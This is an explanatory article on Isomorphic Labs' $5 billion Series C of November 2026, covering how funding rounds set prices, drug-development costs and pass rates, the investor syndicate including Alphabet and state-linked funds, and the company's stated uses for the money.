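# Isomorphic Labs' $5 billion Series C of November 2026

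## The company, the deal and the terms needed to follow it

On 17 November 2026 Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced that it had raised $5 billion in a Series C. Series A, B and C are the successive rounds in which a private company sells new shares to investors. Two American investment firms, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, led this round, six months after a Series B of $2.1 billion. Dina reported in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* (2026) that Isomorphic did not disclose its valuation, which Bloomberg had put at about $50 billion earlier in the month. No Isomorphic drug has entered a human trial, but in its announcement Isomorphic Labs (2026) wrote of positive preclinical results, from laboratory and animal work, "setting the stage for clinical entry". MoveTheNeedle.news, in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn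 for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), put the company's total announced funding at $7.7 billion, including a $600 million round from March 2025.

### From AlphaFold to a drug company

Isomorphic grew out of research on protein shapes at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and where other molecules can attach to it. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind model, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for this work.

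Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to use that kind of prediction to develop medicines. The company told a UK parliamentary committee in written evidence that its mission was to use AI to "one day solve all disease". Its name comes from mathematics, where two things are isomorphic if they have the same structure. The founders had a hunch that this was true of biology and information science.

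In 2024 Isomorphic and Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. A small molecule is a compact chemical compound such as aspirin, and most familiar pills contain one. AlphaFold 2 gives a chemist the predicted shape of a protein, and AlphaFold 3 also predicts how a particular small molecule might bind to it.

That is still a long way from a drug. "A structure prediction is not a medicine", Isomorphic Labs writes on its website. It says a medicine has to change what its target does, leave similar molecules in the body alone, and safely alter the course of a disease. A predicted structure helps with only part of the first requirement. It shows where a molecule might sit but not how tightly it binds (its binding affinity), and a molecule that binds loosely may do nothing at any dose a patient could tolerate. The molecule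 must also get into the body, reach the right tissue, last long enough to act and do no serious harm on the way. Even a drug that blocks its target protein perfectly can leave the patient just as ill if that protein wasn't driving the disease. Isomorphic built its unpublished set of models, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), to predict affinity and other properties that a structure leaves out, but only testing in patients can settle whether acting on the target helps.

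The company has its headquarters in London and offices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in Lausanne, Switzerland. Hassabis is chief executive and Max Jaderberg is president.

Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet while continuing to lead Isomorphic, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a pair of staff messages by Sundar Pichai and Hassabis that Google published in August 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over running the laboratory and reports to Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Press articles from November that still describe Hassabis as running DeepMind are out of date.

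The two messages differ slightly on how Hassabis will spend the time this frees. Pichai described a role that lets him put his "full attention" on the future of artificial general intelligence. Hassabis wrote that he would also be "leaning into" his work at Isomorphic, which investors in the Series C were presumably counting on.

### How a funding round sets a price

In a venture round, the company creates new shares and sells them to investors, and the company receives the money. Sometimes existing holders sell old shares at the same time, and that money goes to them instead. The lead investor negotiates the price and terms with the company and usually puts in a large part of the money. The other investors mostly join on those terms. Together with the lead, they are called the syndicate.

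The lead investor and the company negotiate the pre-money valuation, which is the company's value just before the new money arrives. Together with the size of the investment, it determines the share price and how much of the company the new shares represent. Suppose a hypothetical company has 100 million shares and a pre-money valuation of $20 billion. Each share costs $200, so a $5 billion investment buys 25 million new shares. The company then has 125 million shares and a post-money valuation of $25 billion, the old value plus the new cash. The new shares make up 20% of the company. Someone who held 10% before the round and bought nothing in it now holds 8%. This reduction is called dilution, and it is one reason existing investors often buy into later rounds.

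A report that a round "values a company at" some sum can refer to the company's value before the investment (pre-money) or after it (post-money). In a $5 billion round, the two differ by $5 billion.

A valuation reached this way is also less reliable than the market value of a listed company. It is the price that a handful of buyers paid for one batch of shares, multiplied by the total number of shares. That batch is often worth more per share than the rest, because venture investors commonly receive preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything if the company is sold cheaply. Isomorphic announced neither a share price nor any such terms. It did call the round oversubscribed, which means that investors offered more money than the company took. That is evidence of demand at the agreed price, and perhaps that the company could have set a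 higher one, but it is not evidence about the drugs.

### From target to approved drug

Drug discovery usually begins with a target, most often a protein whose activity seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for molecules that act on it and refine the promising ones until they have a single candidate. In evidence to Parliament, Isomorphic said that this process takes the industry six years on average and that AI could shorten it to months.

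The candidate then goes through preclinical testing in cells and animals. Before testing it in people in the United States, the developer must file an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, that includes data on toxicity and from animal studies. Other countries have similar requirements. Phase 1 trials then test mainly safety and dose in a few dozen people, Phase 2 trials look for first signs of effect in a few hundred, and Phase 3 trials test for benefit in even larger groups and run long enough to catch side effects that are rare or slow to appear. If the results hold up, the regulator reviews all the evidence and decides whether to approve the drug.

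The table gives American averages for each step. Durations, costs and the first column of pass rates come from Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, who worked from trial contracts, regulatory databases and published estimates. The second column of pass rates is newer. It comes from the data firm Citeline, whose parent company published it in Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

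| Stage | Mean duration (months) | Cash cost per candidate (millions of 2018 dollars) | Pass rate, 2000–2018 data | Pass rate, 2014–2023 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 31.2 | 11.8 | 68.0% | not covered |
| Phase 1 | 27.8 | 7.1 | 60.2% | 47% |
| Phase 2 | 34.0 | 21.0 | 35.9% | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 38.0 | 89.3 | 65.5% | 55% |
| Regulatory review | 16.2 | 2.6 | 88.3% | 92% |

A candidate has to pass every stage, so the rates multiply. On the older figures 8.5% of candidates that start preclinical testing reach the market, and 12.5% of those that start Phase 1. On Citeline's figures only 6.7% of drugs entering Phase 1 get through. The decline looks real: Chancellor (2024), introducing the Citeline analysis, recalls that the same database gave 10.4% in 2014. It is not all bad news, however. Norstella attributes part of the drop to biomarkers, measurable signs in the body that let a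 company see early that a drug is not working and stop before the expensive trials. (The FDA's own public guide has just 25 to 30% of drugs passing Phase 3, which is far below both columns and hard to square with either.)

Success rates for individual diseases differ widely from these averages. Isomorphic's own programmes are in oncology, one of the harder fields, and immunology. Sertkaya and colleagues put the chance of getting from preclinical work to approval at 4.1% for cancer drugs, half the general rate, and 11.9% for drugs that act on the immune system.

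#### What a drug costs

The cash costs in the table add up to about $132 million, and studies after approval bring the total to $173 million. That total assumes the drug succeeds at every stage. To include the cost of failures, Sertkaya and colleagues divide the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug entering it reaches the market. A Phase 1 programme costs $7.1 million and has a 12.5% chance, so they count about $57 million of Phase 1 spending for each approved drug, most of it on drugs that failed. Doing this for every stage raises the total to $516 million. The money could also have earned a return elsewhere during the years of development, and charging 11% a year for that brings the figure to $879 million.

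Counting failures and the cost of capital makes preclinical work a much larger share of the cost of a successful drug. Its share is 7% in cash terms, 27% once failures are counted, and 40% with the cost of capital as well, because preclinical work comes first and so many candidates fail after it. This would suit a company whose whole pitch is better candidates at the start. But the preclinical figure is shaky, because there are hardly any good data on preclinical spending, and Sertkaya and colleagues took theirs from a ratio in an older study.

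Other estimates are higher. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, studied 268 developers and estimated a median cost of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion per new drug, including failures and the cost of capital. A few very expensive drugs pull the mean up. The consultancy Deloitte gives the highest estimate in *Navigating the GLP-1 boom*, at $2.67 billion per drug in 2025, including failures, for 20 of the largest drug companies. The estimates differ largely because of method. Sertkaya and colleagues build up from the cost of a trial per patient, while Deloitte starts from a large company's total spending on research and development. At Deloitte's average, $5 billion pays for fewer than two approved drugs, and at Mulcahy and colleagues' median it pays for about seven. Either number is small compared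 with the ambition of solving all disease, unless Isomorphic can develop drugs for far less than these estimates.

#### Where the time goes

The durations in the table overlap because a company can begin Phase 2 before it has finished every Phase 1 study. If each stage is counted only until the next one starts, the total from preclinical work to approval is just under ten years, with a little over seven of those after the first human dose.

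Recent figures are worse. Clinical development took 10 years from end to end in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before, according to IQVIA data in *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), an article by one of the research firm's executives. Finding and enrolling patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9, and programmes also lost time between trials. A better molecule would not obviously reduce either delay. So even if Isomorphic is right that AI can cut discovery from six years to months, the animal tests and roughly a decade of trials would remain.

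Higher pass rates would probably bring the larger gain. If Phase 2 success doubled from 28% to 56% and nothing else changed, the overall chance of success for a drug entering trials would also double, to about 13%. Whether better design can do this depends on why drugs fail. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, reviewed six decades of published figures and attributed 77% of clinical failures to biological causes, meaning the drug was unsafe, did not work, or did not behave in the body as it should. Several of them belong to groups that campaign against animal testing, and they argue in the paper for alternatives to it, so they have a stake in attributing failures to biology. But they counted undisclosed reasons as non-biological, which would tend to lower their figure.

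But "biological" covers both failures of design and failures in the choice of target. A better design engine might have avoided a molecule that is toxic or badly absorbed. If a well-made molecule acts on the wrong target, though, no improvement in fit or affinity will make it treat the disease.

There is some early evidence on whether AI has been improving molecules or the choice of targets. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compared drug programmes at small companies that had used AI with programmes at similar companies that had not. In the AI group, 75% of programmes passed Phase 1, well above the rate in the other group. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2. This is roughly what one would expect if AI had so far produced cleaner molecules but not chosen better targets, although the sample is small and there were too few Phase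 3 results to analyse.

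## Who invested

Isomorphic has no trial results, so all its investors have bought shares on preclinical evidence, most of it unpublished. Alphabet was the only funder until the spring of 2025, according to Sifted's *DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs raises $600m from Thrive Capital* (2025). Three rounds in less than twenty months then brought in nine more named investors, two of which are Alphabet funds.

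### Three rounds and $7.7 billion

Isomorphic Labs announced the first of these rounds on 31 March 2025 and the second on 12 May 2026 (Isomorphic Labs, 2025, 2026). The table combines those announcements with the one from November.

| Round | Announced | Amount | Lead | Other new investors | Other returning investors | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outside round | 31 March 2025 | $600 million | Thrive Capital | GV | Alphabet | $0.6 billion |
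| Series B | 12 May 2026 | $2.1 billion | Thrive Capital | MGX, Temasek, CapitalG, UK Sovereign AI Fund | Alphabet, GV | $2.7 billion |
| Series C | 17 November 2026 | $5 billion | Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital | Andreessen Horowitz, "several other new investors" | Alphabet, Thrive Capital, GV, CapitalG, MGX, Temasek, UK Sovereign AI Fund | $7.7 billion |

The company did not give its first funding round a letter, but the next was a Series B, so the first was in effect a Series A.

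Two later articles give the wrong date for that first round. Pratty (2026), in *DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1bn*, puts it in May 2025, and UKTN's *Isomorphic Labs raises £1.6bn to scale AI drug design engine* (2026) puts it in April. The company dated its announcement 31 March, and Sifted, which later published Pratty's article, covered the round the same day. Isomorphic therefore went more than thirteen months between its first and second rounds, then only six months before the third, which was more than twice as large as the second.

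The $7.7 billion includes money from Alphabet, which bought shares in every round, but leaves out whatever Alphabet spent on the company between 2021 and early 2025.

### Alphabet as owner and investor

Isomorphic could sell shares to outsiders because Alphabet had set it up as a separate company, although the stated reasons for the separation had more to do with staff. Colin Murdoch, its former president, told Sifted in 2025 that designing drugs takes chemists, pharmacologists and biologists, and that DeepMind had no career ladder for them. Pratty reports that Murdoch also thought a separate company could have a clearer mission and its own culture.

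Alphabet has invested directly and through two funds that it finances. GV, formerly Google Ventures, is its venture fund, and CapitalG backs larger and more mature companies. Isomorphic named ten backers in November and listed Alphabet and the two funds separately, which makes the syndicate look somewhat broader than it is.

The amount Alphabet paid is not public for any of the rounds. Isomorphic described Alphabet's part as "follow-on capital" in March 2025 and "continued significant investment" in November 2026. In a $5 billion round, "significant" could mean a few hundred million dollars or most of the total. Alphabet could have paid for all three rounds itself, so the outside money presumably served a purpose besides funding the company. It spreads the risk of a business that may lose money for a decade and produces a share price that Alphabet did not set alone.

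Alphabet's public comments have been warm but a little guarded. In the May announcement, Ruth Porat, president and chief investment officer of Alphabet and Google, praised "extraordinary progress" but also referred to the technology's "early promise". Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, said without qualification in the same document, "Our drug design engine works". Krishna Yeshwant, managing partner at GV, gave a more specific reason for investing, saying that Isomorphic's approach could produce medicines "better understood earlier in the process". This amounts to a claim that fewer drugs will fail in trials, which is the right claim to make because failures account for so much of the cost of a drug. The November announcement includes no statement from Alphabet or either of its funds.

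Alphabet's purchases, even if they were large, are weak evidence that the price was right. Suppose the hypothetical company from the previous section, with 100 million shares at $200 each, raises $5 billion, and a parent that owns 80% of it buys 80% of the new shares. The parent pays $4 billion for 20 million shares and ends up with 100 million out of 125 million, which is still 80%. If the price were $400, the parent would also spend $4 billion and own 80%, because it would get only 10 million shares but the company would issue half as many, leaving the parent with 90 million out of 112.5 million.

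If Alphabet buys less than 80% of the round, it benefits from a higher price, because outside investors then get a smaller share of the company for their money. A new investor putting in $1 billion gets 4% of the company at $200 a share and 2.2% at $400, so it has every reason to push the price down. Alphabet's continued buying shows that it still wants to fund Isomorphic, which is important for a company facing years of trials, but only the investors who had no shares beforehand provide evidence about the price.

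### Thrive and the two new leads

Thrive Capital, a New York firm run by Joshua Kushner, was a new investor in March 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet’s AI Drug Unit Raises $600 Million From OpenAI Backer* (2025) pointed out that the choice was slightly surprising because Thrive had also invested in OpenAI, Google's rival. The overlap grew in 2026, when OpenAI released a model for the life sciences, and Pratty counts it among Isomorphic's competitors.

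Thrive already owned shares by the Series B, so a high price raised the paper value of its existing stake but also made its new shares more expensive. Kushner said at the time that Thrive's conviction in the team had "only deepened" over the past year. That may well be true, and Thrive did invest more, but an existing shareholder that was buying more would be unlikely to say anything else.

In November, two firms that the company had not previously named as investors took over the lead from Thrive, which stayed in as an ordinary participant. This makes the Series C price better evidence of the company's value than the Series B price, but how much better depends on things outsiders cannot see, such as what protection the new shares carry if the company does badly. There is no sign that Thrive wanted to lead again and could not, and it may not have wanted to lead a round as large as $5 billion.

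#### What the new leads said

Greenoaks is a technology investor based in San Francisco. Neil Mehta, its founder and managing partner, called drug discovery "an optimization challenge of almost infinite scale" in Isomorphic Labs' announcement. He argues that Isomorphic's deep learning systems can predict complex biological behaviour accurately enough to guide the discovery of new medicines. If finding a drug is mostly a search through an enormous number of possible molecules, the company with the best predictions should find good candidates faster than its rivals, and more money for models and computing should widen its lead.

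This is a fair description of designing a molecule for a known target, but less so of choosing the target. An optimiser needs a score to improve, and there is often no reliable score for whether blocking a certain protein will help patients until somebody treats them. The IQVIA comparison in the previous section supports this. Mehta may be betting that Isomorphic's models will get better at choosing targets too.

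Sequoia Capital is one of the oldest venture firms in Silicon Valley. It was among Google's first venture investors, in 1999, though that is probably too long ago to matter here. Konstantine Buhler, the partner who spoke for the firm, said Isomorphic was building "foundational technology for the future of medicine" and admired how the team had turned advanced AI into "a growing portfolio of drug candidates". The second remark is more useful because people outside the company will eventually be able to check whether those candidates enter trials.

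Neither Greenoaks nor Sequoia named a drug, a target or an experimental result in its statement for the press release. Their reasons for investing were probably more specific than what they said publicly, because a firm leading a round of this size would normally have examined unpublished data first.

#### How independent the newcomers were

An outside lead investor can still overpay. When several investors bid for something nobody can value precisely, the winners tend to be those with the highest estimates, which on average are too high. Economists call this the winner's curse. It should be worst where there is the least hard information, and a drug company with no drug in trials is close to that extreme.

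The newcomers' investment is also not a fully independent judgement of the science, because Greenoaks and Sequoia were partly paying for Alphabet's willingness to keep funding Isomorphic. Ben Zercher, a biotech analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told BioSpace after the Series B that investors had spent two years pushing AI drug developers to show clinical specifics instead of promising platforms. Isomorphic seemed to be exempt, which Zercher attributed to Alphabet's backing and a "DeepMind halo". Some of this favourable treatment is rational, since a company with a very rich parent is less likely to run out of cash halfway through a trial, which makes its shares worth more.

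None of the ten named backers is a drug company or a specialist biotech fund, although several invest in medicine. Specialists are best placed to read preclinical data sceptically. Some specialists may be among the "several other new investors", whom the company did not identify. The company named Andreessen Horowitz, another large Silicon Valley venture firm, but published no statement from it.

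All the earlier investors took part again in November, which is mildly reassuring because existing shareholders in a private company usually see more of its results than outsiders do. It would have been a bad sign if several had stayed away. However, four of the six that the company listed alongside Alphabet had joined only in May, so they had just six months to learn anything new. Investors can also take part by buying very few shares.

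### The state-linked funds

Three of the investors that joined in May belong to governments or have close ties to them. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) described that round as bringing new support from sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's money. MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment company that concentrates on AI, and Temasek is owned by the government of Singapore and invests across many industries. Isomorphic published no statement from either fund in May or November, so their reasons are unknown. Both routinely make large investments abroad, and the simplest guess is that they expect a profit.

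The British government has said much more publicly. Its Sovereign AI Fund opened on 16 April 2026 with £500 million, according to the UK Government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. The fund is meant to invest in promising British AI companies and help them grow in the UK. Less than a month after opening, it bought shares in Isomorphic, its third equity investment.

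The UK government has not disclosed how much its Sovereign AI fund invested in Isomorphic, but the amount was probably small. Officials wrote in the notes to *Government’s Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company* that a typical investment would be around £1–10 million, that each company's circumstances would differ, and that they would not comment on individual sums. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) converts the fund's £500 million to $675 million. At that rate, £10 million is $13.5 million, or about 0.6% of the Series B. Even the entire fund would have covered less than a third of that round.

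Besides cash, the fund offers startups a package that includes up to a million hours of computing on specialised AI chips, visa decisions within one working day, ten free visas for researchers, and help with regulation and access to data. Sovereign AI (2026) promised Isomorphic visas and access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. As a sister company of Google, Isomorphic needs free computing less than most startups do. The visas and the help with data and regulators may be worth more to it, since it has to recruit scientists from abroad and will soon have to deal with the regulators that approve trials.

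Still, it is an odd investment for this fund. When the government launched the fund in April, it said that early backing would reduce Britain's reliance on "a small number of foreign tech giants". In May it put public money into a company that one of those giants had created and funded. The Stack highlighted the mismatch with the headline *UK government's "pre-seed to growth" fund invests in Google-owned AI lab's $2.1bn*. The government called Isomorphic "a brilliant UK firm" and did not mention Google or Alphabet.

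One argument for the purchase is that Isomorphic employs scientists in London and could have built its laboratories elsewhere. Joséphine Kant, the fund's head of ventures, argued that the company is one of the most consequential in the world and is "being built in Britain". The shares also give the taxpayer some part of any profit. But a stake of a fraction of one per cent would not normally let its holder stop a sale or a move overseas, and the government has not announced any special rights. It is therefore hard to see how the stake would keep decisions about the company in Britain, if that was the aim.

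The fund has since grown and joined other large rounds. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £60 million for it in October. In November, the fund backed the chip designer Fractile in a round of more than £500 million, in which CapitalG also invested, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The fund seems willing to provide only a very small part of the money in rounds of this size.

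### Stakes, votes and the word "oversubscribed"

None of Isomorphic's three announcements gives any investor's share of a round or the size of Alphabet's remaining stake. Bloomberg Law called the company "Alphabet Inc.-owned" in March 2025, and Dina still called it "the Alphabet drug discovery company" in November 2026, but neither gave a percentage. The Series C alone cannot have reduced Alphabet's holding by much, because at the reported valuation of about $50 billion the new shares come to roughly a tenth of the company, and Alphabet bought some of them. It is harder to judge how much of the company went to outsiders in the first two rounds, because Isomorphic disclosed no valuation for those either.

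Knowing each investor's exact percentage would not be enough to tell who controls Isomorphic. Lead investors often get a board seat and a veto over major decisions such as selling the company, and a founder or parent can hold shares with extra votes. Isomorphic has not announced whether Greenoaks, Sequoia or Thrive received any such rights. British companies must report new shares, and anyone who controls more than a quarter of the shares or votes, to the public register at Companies House. Those filings could help show who controls the company, but they would not include private agreements between shareholders.

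The arrangement matters most if Alphabet and the other investors come to want different things. Alphabet might prefer to keep Isomorphic's models close to Google's own research for many years, but a venture firm has to return money to its own investors, so it will eventually want a stock market listing or a sale. It is unknown whether the outside investors could force one.

Isomorphic called the Series C "oversubscribed", a word it had not used for either earlier round. This suggests that the company had some choice of investors. But it did not say how far offers exceeded $5 billion, and investors who expect to get only part of what they request have a reason to request more than they want. It also did not say whose offers it counted. If it included Alphabet's "significant investment", outside investors may have offered less than $5 billion in total.

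## What the company says the money is for

Isomorphic Labs has published no budget for the $5 billion. Its November announcement described five lines of work but gave no sum, date or order of priority for any of them. The company says it will develop IsoDDE further, expand "deeper into new biology" with more advanced models, create a network of partners to study how diseases work, build global infrastructure for AI-led bioengineering, and continue building an organisation to take its drugs into trials. The word "proceeds" appears only in the sentence about trials. The rest reads more like a description of work the company is already doing and would do faster with more money.

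### What changed between May and November

The list for the Series B was shorter and more ordinary. In May the company planned to spend the $2.1 billion on developing and using IsoDDE, moving more drug programmes towards the clinic, and hiring in AI, engineering, drug design and clinical work (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Fortune (2026), which spoke to Hassabis later that month, reported that the money would also pay for more computing.

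The May and November announcements both include the engine and the drug programmes. The models of new biology, the disease partners and the bioengineering infrastructure are new in November. The clinical organisation is only partly new, because in May the company already planned to hire clinical staff, and in November it described a "continued build". The November announcement no longer lists hiring as a separate use.

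The emphasis has also changed. Hassabis said in May that Isomorphic had shown its approach to be fundamentally sound and would now concentrate on scaling it up. Six months later, much of the list was research into things the engine does not yet do. The company may have concluded that better molecules alone would not be enough. It may also have needed a bigger list to justify $5 billion than the one it had just used to justify $2.1 billion.

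### The engine and "pretty much all modalities"

Maturing IsoDDE probably means running more rounds of a cycle that most AI drug designers use, in which models propose molecules, chemists make a few of them, laboratories measure how they behave, and the measurements go back into training. The company has published some evidence of how well the engine predicts, but a model that does well on familiar proteins can still fail on an unusual one, and finding those failures is expensive because it requires making and testing the molecule. The money would go on computing, researchers and laboratory work, in unknown proportions. It would presumably also pay for the AI agents that the company said in November "navigate and reason over" complex biological systems.

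Dina reported that Hassabis told Bloomberg the money would take Isomorphic beyond small molecules into "pretty much all modalities" (types of drug substance), including large-molecule biologics. This differs slightly from the company's announcements in May and November, which both described IsoDDE as already working across multiple modalities. The most likely explanation is that the models can handle antibodies and other large molecules, but most of the drug programmes so far have been for small molecules.

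Moving into biologics changes a company more than it changes a model. Chemists synthesise small molecules, which patients can often swallow. Manufacturers usually grow antibodies in living cells, and patients need an injection or infusion. The two kinds of drug need different laboratory tests and factories, and partly different staff. They also fail in different ways, because the immune system may attack a large protein it recognises as foreign.

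The company has a good commercial reason to move into biologics. According to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), they accounted for 12 of the 46 new drugs that its main drug centre approved in 2025. A company that designed only small molecules could not compete in at least a quarter of the market for new drugs, and some targets have no pocket that a small molecule could fit into.

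### Models of whole cells and the data they need

The company did not define "new biology". In the announcement, Hassabis referred to "foundational biology models" and a deeper understanding of disease. This might mean something like the "virtual cell" he discussed in an earlier interview. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he wanted to build this model, which would predict what an intervention will do before anyone tries it on a patient.

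Such a model would have to predict how a cell responds to a drug, which is quite different from IsoDDE's present job. Suppose a drug blocks a protein that tells tumour cells to divide. A binding model can estimate how tightly the drug binds to that protein. It cannot predict that the cell will respond by making more of a second protein that sends the same signal, so that the tumour keeps growing. A good model of the cell could predict this, and chemists might then drop the target or plan to block both proteins. This is the most promising item on the list, because it addresses the choice of target, where AI has so far made little visible difference to trial results.

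It is also the item least certain to work. AlphaFold learned from a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had been adding to since the 1970s. There is no archive of comparable size and quality on how different human cells respond to disturbances, and spending on computing cannot make up for the missing measurements.

#### The Virtual Biology Initiative

About six weeks before it announced the Series C, Isomorphic joined the Virtual Biology Initiative, an effort to collect such data. Biohub, a nonprofit research institute backed by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, started the initiative in April 2026 and expanded it on 7 October. The members will measure how cells respond to interventions across far more cell types and conditions than anyone has studied, and develop better instruments to do so. One method, cryo-electron tomography, shows the inside of a frozen cell in nearly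 atomic detail. Other tools will image millions to billions of cells in living tissue.

Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) gives the total commitment as $1.8 billion, which breaks down as follows:

| Contributor | Amount | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | $400 million for new measurement technology, $100 million for research outside Biohub; pledged in April |
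| US Department of Energy | More than $500 million over five years | Laboratory measurement, modelling and computing |
| US National Institutes of Health | More than $500 million | Existing datasets, valued at what the government spent to produce them |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million together | Investment in new technologies and datasets |

Only about $800 million of the headline figure was both new and still to be spent. The American government has already spent more than a quarter of the total, and Biohub had announced its own $500 million six months earlier. Several research institutes, including the Broad Institute and the Wellcome Sanger Institute, are also taking part, and Nvidia is contributing computing infrastructure and expertise.

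Isomorphic's contribution to the initiative is not public. If the three companies split the total equally, its share would be $100 million, or 2% of the Series C, and it cannot be more than $300 million. The money may not come from the Series C, because Isomorphic committed it in October, when it had whatever remained of the $2.1 billion from May. The company did not mention the initiative in its November announcement.

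Jaderberg said in Biohub's announcement that the necessary data were beyond what "any single organization can produce today". That is a notable admission from a company about to raise $5 billion, and it seems right. Biohub intends to make the data public, so Isomorphic will not own the most important data for its most ambitious models.

Constantin (2026), in *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub's $1.8bn AI biology push*, reported that commercial funders will have exclusive access for one year before each release. Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, told Axios that companies needed some incentive to join. Isomorphic is the only drug developer among the three companies putting in money, so the year could be worth more to it than to Meta or Google DeepMind. A year is long enough to train a model and pick some targets, but far too short to find out in patients whether those targets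 were right.

### Disease partners, infrastructure and trials

Isomorphic says its new "partner ecosystem" will advance the understanding of "mechanistic disease biology", meaning the chain of causes that leads from a faulty gene or protein to a patient's symptoms. The company named no members. Hospitals, university laboratories and biobanks would be useful partners because they hold tissue samples and medical records that an AI company cannot generate. If Isomorphic does work with such institutions, the partnerships would differ from those with Novartis, Eli Lilly and Johnson & Johnson, because Isomorphic would probably pay for access instead of being paid for its designs.

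The "global infrastructure" for bioengineering is the vaguest of the five uses. It might mean data centres, automated laboratories, new offices or all of these, and the company gave no locations or sizes. Computing is surely part of it. Hassabis told Bloomberg that the supply was already secure, but Isomorphic still has to pay for it. The company has not disclosed whether it rents its computers from Google. If it does, some of the money that Alphabet invested will return to Alphabet as revenue, and the round will have cost Alphabet less than it appears.

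Translational work carries laboratory results over to patients. Before a first trial, researchers must estimate a safe starting dose from animal data, identify the patients most likely to respond, and find a biomarker that shows whether the drug is acting on its target. The clinical organisation then needs doctors to design the trial, specialists to deal with regulators, a manufacturer that can make the drug to clinical standards, and hospitals willing to enrol patients.

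Small drug companies commonly pay contractors to do most of this. A permanent organisation makes more sense for a company that expects a steady flow of drugs, so the plan is at least consistent with Isomorphic's ambitions. It is less clear what would make it "AI-first". Models might help to choose doses and patients, which could raise the pass rate in Phase 2, but they cannot shorten the time it takes to see whether a tumour has stopped growing. Fiona Marshall, head of biomedical research at Novartis, told Fortune that AI might eventually take five years off discovery but that nobody could use an algorithm to skip human safety trials. Novartis is one of Isomorphic's partners, so she has no obvious reason to understate what the technology can do.

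### "Hundreds of drugs a year"

Hassabis told Bloomberg that Isomorphic was trying to build "a platform to do hundreds of drugs a year". In the January interview with Fortune, he said "dozens of drugs each year". Either the goal grew about tenfold in ten months, or at least one of the figures was imprecise.

For comparison, the FDA's main drug centre approved an average of about 47 new drugs a year from 2016 to 2025, across all companies. The annual count ranged from 22 in 2016 to 59 in 2018. Including the centre that handles vaccines and gene therapies raises the 2025 total from 46 to 58. In 2026, the main centre had approved 57 by 24 November, according to Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* (2026), which tracks the agency's list. If Hassabis meant approved drugs, even 200 a year would be more than four times the whole industry's usual number of US approvals.

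He more likely meant drugs that Isomorphic designs, most of which would fail later. If 200 of them entered Phase 1 each year, between 13 and 25 would eventually reach the market at the industry's pass rates, depending on whether one uses the newer or the older data. Isomorphic alone would still account for between a quarter and a half of the new drugs the FDA usually approves in a year.

The FDA could probably handle the paperwork, since it received more than 3,000 applications to begin human testing in 2025, though far from all were for new molecules. Cost is a bigger obstacle. Since about a third of candidates fail in preclinical testing, a company would have to start with 294 to get 200 into trials. At Sertkaya and colleagues' average costs, preclinical work and Phase 1 would cost about $4.9 billion a year, nearly the entire Series C.

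Isomorphic hopes to lower these costs and failure rates, and partners could pay for many of the trials. "Do" may mean "design", with other companies developing most of the drugs. But then Isomorphic would not need a large clinical organisation of its own, so it presumably wants to develop some drugs itself and leave others to partners. Hassabis says more than 20 programmes are under way, and it will be a long time before anyone can tell whether "hundreds" was an actual plan.

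### How far $5 billion would go

The same averages show roughly how many drugs Isomorphic could test if it spent the whole round on testing. Large companies have reported much higher trial costs. *Drug Development*, a 2024 report by Sertkaya and Berger for the US health department, cites a 2016 study by DiMasi and colleagues that put the cost of the three trial phases at $25.3 million, $58.6 million and $255.4 million. The table uses both sets of costs and assumes that no drug fails.

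| If all $5 billion went on | Programmes at Sertkaya and colleagues' costs (2018 dollars) | Programmes at DiMasi and colleagues' costs (2013 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 only | 704 | 198 |
| Phase 3 only | 56 | 20 |
| Phases 1 to 3 | 43 | 15 |
| Preclinical work and Phases 1 to 3 | 39 | not available |

All these numbers are somewhat too low for 2026, because prices have risen since both studies. But the difference between the columns is much larger than inflation, and most of it comes from Phase 3. A third estimate, which Sertkaya and Berger also cite, is lower than either. Moore and colleagues examined 138 pivotal trials, the trials used to support an approval, for 59 drugs approved in 2015 and 2016. They found a median cost of $19 million per trial, or around $45 million per drug at a little over two trials each. Cancer trials cost more, with a median of $31.7 million in a later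 study by the same group.

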